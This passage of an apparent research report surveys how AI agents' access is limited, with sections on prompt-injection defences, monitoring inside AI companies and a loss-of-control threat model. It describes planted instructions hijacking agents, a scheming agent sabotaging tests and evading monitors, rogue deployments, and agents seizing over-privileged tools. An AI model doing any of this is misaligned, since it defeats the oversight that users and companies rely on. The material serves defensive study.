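| Private data | It works without sensitive data, for example in a test environment | It can't manage a real inbox | It can still send spam |
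| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The user has to read the drafts | The user approves without reading, or a trusted colleague acts on a false request |

An email assistant needs private data to be useful, so the choice is between ignoring messages from strangers and having the user check drafts. Checking 60 replies a day at 30 seconds each would take a user half an hour. She might find that worthwhile, but the assistant could no longer handle her mail while she sleeps. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits background work badly, because human approval there is disruptive or ineffective.

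Approval can also become a habit. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but people who approve nearly every request may not look closely at a harmful one. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its rule can fail.

An agent can recover some of the lost usefulness by changing its pair of properties during a session. For example, it could research a supplier on the open web without access to company files, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before opening the company's contracts to compare prices. The order matters because an agent that read the contracts first could leak their contents once it went online.

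Pirch and colleagues describe agents that keep a long-term memory and add parts of it to later prompts. If an agent reads an instruction that ends up in this memory, the instruction could carry over into new sessions, which are supposed to start without earlier context.

The rule also has a narrower purpose than limiting exposure. Meta's example of a permitted agent that doesn't process untrustworthy input is a coding assistant that can access and change production systems. As far as anyone has reported, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had much the same two properties, and no attacker was involved. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

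### How persuasive AI systems are

An agent that needs a person to do something has to persuade them, unless they simply obey. The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Several of them work at AISI, which funded the research.

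In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI system or human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. They did not know whether they were talking to an AI system or a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

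Prizes of up to £1,000 gave all the human persuaders except the ordinary crowd workers a strong incentive to persuade. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had paid time to research them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
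| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each effect is the change in agreement beyond that of the control group. For the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They then packed more facts into their conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. (The 4.1 compares the coached debaters with the AI in the second experiment. The same kind of comparison within the first experiment puts the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching at 6.0.)

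The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People changed their minds more in conversations with more checkable claims, and the accuracy of those claims made little difference. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

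The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professionals from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, more than three times the professionals' increase of about 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later.

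### Would it work on someone who grants access?

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether an AI system could persuade someone to hand over a permission, and their results are mixed evidence on that question. The donation experiment comes closest because it measured an action. But the participants were giving a small sum they had just received to a respectable charity, with no rule against it. An administrator who grants access is responsible for the result and may have a procedure to follow and a colleague to consult, which are reasons to resist that the participants did not have.

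The AI's main advantage, its long and immediate answers in live conversation, may also matter less at work. The participants were paid to take part, whereas an administrator with 40 tickets to close may not read 294 words, and an email gives her time to check the claims. The participants were also talking to strangers. An agent that has helped the administrator for months may get her approval more easily, or she may know its errors well enough to be wary.

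The fading of the effects is less reassuring here than in politics, because an administrator needs to agree only once. She may change her mind a week later, but a standing permission stays in force until someone withdraws it.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention one barrier to persuasive AI systems, which still have to reach people through platforms that check who is allowed in. An agent with an employee's mailbox or a place in the company's chat has already passed that check. The group's experiments measured what AI systems can do when a researcher tells them to persuade, not whether an agent would try it unprompted. In August 2026 AISI reported that an agent under test had pressed a real software maintainer to accept its code, and that the maintainer refused.

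### What stands in the way

A message has no effect until somebody acts on it, and people can notice a problem and refuse, whereas on the control plane PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds. Even after someone is fooled, others may catch the mistake. In April 2025 an Oregon city government sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had already frozen that account over an earlier fraud, so it questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled the money.

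Noticing matters more when an agent has to ask many people. Suppose each person it writes to has a 2% chance of complying and a 10% chance of reporting the message, and that a report ends the attempt. If the agent asks one person at a time, its chance of success before the first report is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 17%,

however long it keeps going. Being able to act for longer doesn't raise that figure. If it writes to 50 people at once, the chance that at least one complies is 64%. Somebody will almost certainly report it, but perhaps too late. A limit on how many people an agent may contact in an hour therefore protects a company in much the same way as a cap on total payments.

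Patience can work if nobody gets suspicious. In 2024 an engineer discovered a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had spent about two years doing useful work on the project and had become one of its maintainers, while other accounts pressed the original maintainer to accept help. He earned his access through persistence, so duration mattered more in this case than initial access. To do the same unaided, an agent would need to stay coherent for far longer than any measured time horizon, though one that could keep notes between sessions might not need to stay coherent for as long.

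People are a safeguard only when they read the messages themselves. A planted email could tell an assistant to send the same email to everyone in its user's address book. If an average user has 200 contacts, 2% of them have assistants that read and send mail unsupervised, and half of those assistants obey, each affected mailbox would spread the instruction to two more on average. The tenth round alone would reach about 1,000 new mailboxes, before allowing for shared contacts. If only 1% of contacts had such assistants, each mailbox would spread it to one other on average, and the spread would die out.

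## Agents with access inside AI companies

AI companies use agents to build their next models. These agents may write code and merge it into the shared code that everyone's work builds on, launch experiments, prepare training data and test new models before release. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database damaged one company's records, but an agent that changed how a model learns could affect everything that every copy of the model later does, including its work on the next model. Because the effect would outlast the agent, even an agent with a short time horizon could cause lasting harm.

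Most of what outsiders know about these agents comes from the companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) collected it in November for *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. By "handoff" they mean the gradual transfer of AI research and development to agents, up to and including decisions about safety and release. They believe that agents already do nearly all of the work, that software does most of the reviewing, and that people still make most of the big decisions. They work at Apollo Research, which has a commercial stake in the subject. It expects AI safety to become "a large market" (Apollo Research, 2026), and the report recommends that outside assessors examine the companies.

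### How much of the work agents do

The companies calculated all the figures below themselves. The figures come from Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's posts, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on measures Anthropic published in September 2026.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at work, Anthropic, August | About 30,000 at any one time | Agents doing research and engineering on the most-used internal platform |
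| Running time, OpenAI, mid-August | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | Eight hours of running time make one agent workday |
| Running time, OpenAI, October | 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day | The same unit |
| Merged code, Anthropic, November | More than 90% | Code that Claude wrote, as a share of all code merged |
| Work that AI "leads", Anthropic, August | 26%, up from under 1% in February | AI does most of a task from a general request, while people supervise and correct it |
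| Work on which AI at least "collaborates", Anthropic, August | More than 90% | AI does large parts of a task under close direction |

The last two rows use a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic placed its work on the scale by examining Slack messages and other internal records. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company-wide share can hide a single line of research in which AI leads every task.

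OpenAI's two figures may not be comparable. Pistillo and colleagues treat the second as a ratio to human workdays, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports it per calendar day, including weekends. If Infobae is right, that is about eight agent workdays per human workday, assuming a five-day week. Neither figure measures how much the agents achieved.

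These figures also don't show what the agents are allowed to do. One agent that could change the training data for the next model might pose much more danger than thirty thousand agents that could each edit one folder. If a person approves Claude's code before it goes in, Claude can write 90% of the code without the authority to merge any of it.

### How much people check

Software does nearly all the checking of agents' actions. At Anthropic, a monitor examines every action on the main platform before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

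Pistillo and colleagues use these numbers to estimate how much agent activity people review. Anthropic says the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags a week imply 50 to 100 million transcripts. People therefore review 0.0001% of them or less. For OpenAI, they infer from a company post that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions were sent for review.

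These percentages cover only dedicated safety review, but researchers also watch their own agents. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

People don't need to read millions of harmless transcripts, but the 50 they do read should include the harmful ones. If the software chose those 50 at random from the flagged transcripts, a harmful one would have a 0.05% chance of being read. If it ranked the flagged transcripts perfectly and fewer than 50 were harmful, people would read all the harmful ones among them. Anthropic has not shown how close its system comes to perfect ranking, and it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarising and human review steps.

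People can also be slow to act. In September an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot from a training run. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. In the formula loss = min(V, r × T), T was nearly three hours. A burst of alerts could take much longer to clear. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to review at 50 a week, though a company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency.

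### Which decisions people keep

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. People also make the most consequential decisions at Anthropic. But in one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

Agents are also starting to influence the ideas behind new AI models. Researchers who worked on the early training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. Those who did the same work on GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The researchers responsible for later training and for safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

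Leaving the final decision to humans may not be enough if agents prepare the options. In an Anthropic trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour in 86% of cases. How much the agents swayed them depends on how often they would have chosen that option anyway. Anthropic says it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more research, but it has not said which decisions.

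### Computing power as a spending limit

Inside an AI company, an agent's closest equivalent to a payment card is its budget of computing power (compute). Running experiments and additional agents requires compute, so the amount an agent can use without approval limits what it can try. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that an AI company would probably make less progress than it does now if it employed all the world's most brilliant people but had a hundredth of the compute.

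The companies publish how much compute agents use, but not how much an agent may use without human approval. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures are the cost of running the agents, and the researchers may have approved all of it.

As with payments, a compute limit on each experiment or agent does not cap the total. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the compute available to groups of agents that can coordinate, as well as to single agents.

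Restricting one use of compute can also shift it to other uses. In August, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments because of its possible hacking ability. Over the following week, compute use in the Astra experiments that OpenAI tracked fell by 59.2%, while use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers made this switch, but an agent with free use of a budget could do the same.

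Anthropic reported that in one sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute used for AI R&D, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven R&D. METR planned to verify how much compute went to safety as part of a study of Anthropic this autumn, but this check was dropped partway through.

### What companies would have to disclose

Pistillo and colleagues want a common reporting standard, drawn up by a US government centre that sets standards for advanced AI. They propose seven measures to start with.

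| Subject | What a company would report |
|---|---|
| Detection | How many deliberately planted flaws get past both the monitors and the human reviewers |
| Response time | How long it takes to flag a problem, begin reviewing it and fix it |
| Automation | How far AI leads each kind of task, and any line of research in which it leads them all |
| Resources | The compute, training runs and tests that agents can use without approval |
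| Reserved decisions | Which major decisions only people may make |
| Human judgment | How often people reject deliberately flawed proposals from agents |
| Breaches | Every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people |

The measures of resources and reserved decisions would come closest to showing the agents' effective authority. The other measures mostly concern how soon people would notice if the agents misused that authority.

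The US airport security agency tests screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their scanner screens. AI companies have also let outsiders test their automated monitors with planted flaws, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of this kind for the people who review what the monitors flag. They add that such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

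### From undetected misalignment to loss of control

Pistillo and colleagues see "a significant chance" that a company will eventually hand control of its research to a misaligned agent without knowing it. The agent could then influence training so that the next model shares its goals, and sabotage the tests that would expose this. The next model would be more capable and could do the same. They call this a "misalignment cycle".

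Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) gives three conditions for threats of this kind: the company uses the agent for AI R&D, the agent is highly capable, and the agent is misaligned and inclined to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue goals its developer did not intend.

Companies already meet the first condition. The second is harder to judge. Breaking a training run may be easy, but giving the next model a particular goal that survives further training and testing is much more difficult. Agents that succeed on fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks probably can't do it reliably.

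The evidence on the third condition is indirect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a misaligned model, and standard tests failed to tell it apart from the company's ordinary models. Passing those tests is therefore weak evidence of alignment, but the result isn't evidence that the ordinary models are misaligned.

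Permissions help a scheming agent by reducing the number of covert acts that must go unnoticed. If monitors and reviewers catch each act 10% of the time, an agent that needs 30 such acts would escape notice in only 4% of attempts, but one whose permissions reduce the number to three would escape in 73%. This is the same formula, p^(n−k), with p as the chance that an act goes unnoticed. But if a monitor has the same blind spots as the agent it watches, an act that escapes notice once may escape every time, so requiring many acts offers much less protection.

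The cycle also requires misalignment to pass from one model to the next. If each generation passed it on with a probability of 80%, it would survive five generations only about a third of the time. More capable models might hide it better, which would raise that probability, but each new model also goes through new training and tests, which might lower it. Pistillo and colleagues give no evidence on which effect is larger.

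Employee-like permissions and undetected misalignment therefore make loss of control possible, but they don't by themselves make it likely. The agent would also need the skill to shape its successors, and the people who approve releases would have to miss what it had done. The possibility is still a good reason to limit agents' authority over training and testing.

### What the companies say

Anthropic mainly argues that Claude does not work fully autonomously on any part of the company's R&D that Anthropic measured. It also rates the risk from misalignment as low in its latest system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model. OpenAI says that people decide what to release, that it paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in in July, and that it will slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough.

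These answers describe the present, and the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Neither company claims to have solved the problem for later stages. OpenAI writes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to well-aligned AI that fully improves itself.

Outsiders have also questioned the companies' assessments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated R&D part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized the size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

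METR's later 11-week investigation, published on 5 November, partly supports the company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people remained in control and mostly used AI as a research assistant. It also found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI. METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

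Anthropic redacted much of that study. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

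Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet that threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that it looks as if Anthropic has already crossed it. McCandlish promised that the company would report on where it stands against the policy.

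## Limiting credentials to the task at hand

Companies usually give employees access by role, because reissuing it for each task would take too long. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and issue access for that task alone. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that in this one respect an agent is easier to govern than an employee.

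### From a task to a credential

Suppose a developer asks her coding assistant to fix a failing build in one repository. With task-scoped credentials, the work goes as follows:

1. The request reaches the agent and also a component outside the language model.
2. That component works out what the task needs, here permission to read and write the code in one repository. It might apply fixed rules, consult a person, or use a second model that sees the request but none of the material the agent will read later.
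3. An issuer creates a credential that carries only those permissions and soon expires. GitHub, for example, can give an app a token that lasts an hour and works only for named repositories and operations.
4. The agent's tools present the credential with each call. The service checks that the credential is genuine and that it covers this operation on this resource, and otherwise refuses the call.
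5. When the task ends, the issuer withdraws the credential. If the issuer fails to do so, the credential expires anyway.

The hard part of limiting credentials is working out what the task needs, because enforcing the limits is mostly established engineering. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) separates the two by having a researcher list the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model can't change that list. One of its set-ups uses a token that names the permitted actions and is tied to a secret key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. This set-up gave the correct result in all eight planned cases, including a stolen token, a replayed request and an attempt to go beyond the permitted action. The result shows that a service can enforce a list of permissions, but not that anyone can write the right list.

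The checks need to run somewhere the agent can't interfere with them. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied enforced their limits on file access at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text. An attacker who took over that code would therefore face no further barrier to reaching the files.

Task-scoped credentials also have drawbacks. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that a company has to run the system that issues them, that narrow permissions can complicate a workflow, and that the agent works less autonomously than one with a long-lived identity.

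### Five places to narrow access

A company can narrow access at several points. The table applies each limit to the request "email Alice last month's sales total".

| What the company limits | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | Only a file reader and an email tool | It could delete mail, if the email tool can |
| Calls it can make | It may send mail but not delete it | It could send the sales file to a stranger |
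| Arguments of a call | The recipient must be Alice | It could send Alice the whole customer list |
| Data that comes back | The file reader returns only the total | It could send Alice a wrong total |
| What a sub-agent inherits | A sub-agent that draws a chart gets the total but no email tool | The chart could be wrong |

Most online services use a standard called OAuth, in which a user lets a program act for her on another service by approving "scopes", such as permission to make transfers. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a scope covers a type of operation, whatever its details. If a user asks her agent to send Bob $100, the bank can only ask her whether the agent may make transfers. Once she agrees, the agent could send any amount to anyone.

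Finer scopes would help only up to a point. The bank could offer a scope for transfers of up to $500, but it would need a different one for each combination of amount and payee. No scope written in advance could limit a transfer to "a quarter of my balance at the other bank", because nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance.

Limits on network addresses leave a similar gap. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a test environment for coding agents that controls which outside services they can contact. An agent can still use a permitted service for the wrong purpose, such as looking up a published solution to its task. Checking each request would narrow the gap, but the company would have to decrypt the agent's traffic.

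### Progent, AgenTRIM and PAuth

In Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's request into a policy that lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use. Ordinary software blocks any other call. The model proposes changes to the policy as the agent learns more.

In the paper's example, a user asks her agent to carry out the tasks listed in a particular email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The email asks for a summary of her recent messages, posted to her own account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy must then allow reading mail and posting to Slack. When the agent learns her Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posting only to her. One of the messages the agent then reads contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email that the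 policy does not grant.

Progent requires somebody to approve any policy change that adds permissions. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one forbade. If it wouldn't, the change takes effect at once. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output might loosen Progent's limits. Such text can fool the model that drafts the policy, but it can't add a permission without approval.

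Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while planted instructions try to divert them. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and they report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests the approver accepted every request for more access, to imitate a careless user, so the improvement came from the quality of the policies the model wrote and not from the approval step. The first policy alone reduced the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. On that benchmark, 6% of policy updates needed approval.

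Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* that AgenTRIM limits the tools an agent can see at each step. A tool hidden at one step can appear later, when the task calls for it.

AgentDojo includes a simpler filter for hiding tools, in which a language model picks the relevant ones. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the filter's results on 76 tasks. With the filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 69.7% of its tasks when not under attack, about as many as without the filter. The paper's own list of allowed tools let through 9.6% of attacks and left 60.1% of tasks complete. The list's figures come from replaying old runs, which counts a task as failed whenever the list blocks a step, even though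 a live agent might have found another way to finish.

In PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, the services set the limits. The user signs her request, and each service uses its own language model to derive the exact call it should expect. Suppose she asks the agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Citi reports a balance of $400 and signs the figure, so the agent can't change it. Chase then accepts a payment of exactly $100 to Citi. If the agent tries anything else, the user is asked whether to allow it.

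Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 altered calls, with changed amounts, substituted tools or skipped conditions. It accepted all the tasks and blocked all the altered calls. They assumed that every request was unambiguous, which makes the expected call much easier to derive. PAuth would also be hard to introduce, because every service would need a language model and would receive the user's request, and the user would have to review each request carefully before sending it.

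| System | Who sets the limits | What happens when a task needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A language model drafts them from the request, and the company can add fixed rules | A person or a preset rule has to approve any added permission |
| AgenTRIM | Software that selects the visible tools at each step | A hidden tool can appear at a later step |
| PAuth | Each service derives the expected call from the signed request | The user has to approve the unexpected call |

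### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, a scheme that penalizes an agent for as long as it holds extra access. The scheme has no field results.

Each agent has a baseline, the small set of permissions it always holds. Its owner also sets an envelope, the most it can ever obtain without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which lists operations and combinations that no agent may have. The agent can acquire permissions beyond its baseline, up to the envelope, but only on a lease that expires, and each acquisition uses up part of a budget that refills over time.

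The price of each permission is based on a weight w, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or permissions). A lease lasts at most 60/w minutes, so an agent can hold a read permission for up to an hour, a write permission for 20 minutes and an administrative one for just under seven.

The weight is then multiplied by a factor that depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. The main one is the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two (untrusted input, private data and the ability to change or send things). If φ is the share of those properties that the session has already acquired, the multiplier is

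s = 1 / (1 − φ).

| Risky properties in the session | φ | s | Cost per minute to read | To write | To administer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Three | 1 | infinite | refused | refused | refused |

The issuer refuses the third property outright, however much budget the agent has left.

Repeated requests also raise the price. Each permission has a factor h, which is 1 for an agent that has asked for nothing recently and rises with every earlier request, including refused ones. In the worked example, an earlier request adds 0.25 to h at first, and half as much after 30 minutes. The total cost per minute is

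s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

with one term for each permission above the baseline. The issuer grants a request only if the budget could pay for everything the agent would then hold for ten minutes. If it couldn't, the owner has to decide. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

The agent sees how much of its budget each permission would use before it chooses a tool, and it can return a permission early to save budget. Parkinson and colleagues hope this will lead it to make plans that need less access, but the issuer enforces the limits whatever the agent does.

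### The scheme applied to a repair and an attack

The worked example again uses the coding assistant and its user's 50 repositories, two of which, A and D, are public. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. The baseline lets the agent read issues in A and D. Strangers can write those issues, so the session already has one risky property.

At minute 40 the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in A. Reading A's code costs 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds another risky property, which raises s to 3, so holding both permissions costs 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then requests write permission. The earlier request raises h for the write permission to about 1.22, so the cost is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute. After six more minutes the agent pushes its fix and returns both permissions.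 The task costs 93 units, compared with 240 if the agent had held both permissions for 20 minutes from the start.

At minute 90 the agent starts a new session to summarise the issues in D. One issue contains an instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it, and the agent obeys.

| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 92 to 99 | The agent gets read access to eight private repositories, one a minute. The cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute |
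| 96 | It tries to open a pull request in D, which would publish the code. The ceiling forbids this |
| 100 | The budget can't support a ninth repository. The owner receives one request, which grows to cover 22 repositories |
| 110 | The budget runs out, and the issuer withdraws access to all eight |
| 125 | The agent tries another pull request. The issuer refuses, because the session has already read private code |
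| 130 | The owner hasn't answered, and the request lapses |

The timeline comes from Parkinson and colleagues' simulation, whose parameters they chose to make the scheme's behaviour visible.

The ceiling prevented the theft in this example. The budget only limited how long the attacker held each of the eight repositories, to between 11 and 18 minutes, which is long enough to copy them. Parkinson and colleagues therefore advise that irreversible operations should be subject to the ceiling or to approval each time.

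The ceiling depends on correct labels and complete coverage. If someone mistakenly labels a tool as unable to communicate externally, the agent could use it to send private code out. A token that a tool server keeps for itself bypasses the issuer.

The scheme would also block some legitimate work. An agent that has read both private code and issues written by strangers can't write to a public repository in the same session, so moving code from a private project to a public one needs an exception from the owner. An attacker could also stop the agent from working by using up the budget, though this wouldn't let the attacker steal anything.

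### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

Pricing access assumes that agents would otherwise choose more access than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests this with ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and government. In each scenario, the agent has six tools, any of which can complete the task. Three are ordinary, and three have broader powers or bypass safeguards. To change an employee's manager, for example, the agent could use the personnel system or write directly to the company's employee database. Human reviewers discarded cases in which an ordinary tool wasn't enough. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of the 11 models tested chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios.

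That figure depends on the test making each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error the first time the agent calls it. When Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran two of Alibaba's Qwen models without these errors, the models called a powerful tool in 8% and 6% of scenarios. With the errors, they called one in 57% and 63% of scenarios before they had tried all the ordinary tools. The result therefore mostly shows how agents react when something breaks, as it did at PocketOS.

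Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues then tested whether it helps to show agents how powerful each tool is. They ran eight models on all 544 scenarios. In one condition, they added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In another, they told the agent to follow least privilege and to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before using a stronger one. A further condition combined the two. The agent could use any tool in every condition. The table shows percentages of scenarios.

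| Model | Powerful tool too early: no help | Labels | Labels and instruction | Task finished: no help | Labels and instruction | Finished without a powerful tool: no help | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 6.8 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 11.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 82.0 | 53.9 | 69.1 | 51.8 |
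| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 66.7 | 82.0 | 3.9 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 5.5 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 18.8 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 11.9 | 20.0 |

"Too early" means before the agent had tried all three ordinary tools. The privilege labels made this less common on every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely did it anyway. Labels of the same length that gave each tool's typical response time did not make it less common on any model, so the agents were responding to what the labels said about privilege.

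On most models, though, the labels alone mainly delayed the choice of a more powerful tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without the labels or the instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With the labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each and then used the same powerful tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which then worked.

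The improvement came with lower task completion for some models. Labels and the instruction together lowered the completion rates of Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B by about five percentage points. With labels alone, Llama-3.1-8B finished 45% of tasks instead of 82%, often because it called tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished few tasks in any condition because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, which is safe but leaves the user to do the work.

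Even with both kinds of help, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a powerful tool, so companies can't rely on agents to limit themselves. The rates also depend on how the test is run. Llama-3.1-8B over-reached in 55.9% of scenarios in the benchmark's original study but in only 12.9% here. The tools were simulated, so neither study measured harm.

### Predicting what a task needs

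Noyan's evaluation, published in September 2026, tests whether a small language model can predict which permissions a task needs, which is the hard part of issuing a task credential. The data are 600 written requests for an invented company with six departments. Each request is labelled with the permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained the model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. An agent receives a permission only if its department may hold it and the model predicts that the task needs it. Fixed rules then remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, except in departments whose work requires them.

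Noyan gives each permission a risk weight from 1 to 3 and measures how much of the total weight each arrangement removes compared with granting all 15 permissions to every task.

| Limits in force | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits only | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task model only | 84.2% | 21% |
| Department limits and task model | 84.4% | 23% |
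| The same, plus fixed rules | 84.4% | 23% |

Limiting access by task removed about three times as much as limiting it by department, but almost a quarter of the tasks could not go ahead without extra permission. The first column also makes any strict system look better than it is, because it counts every removed permission, including those the task needed, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%.

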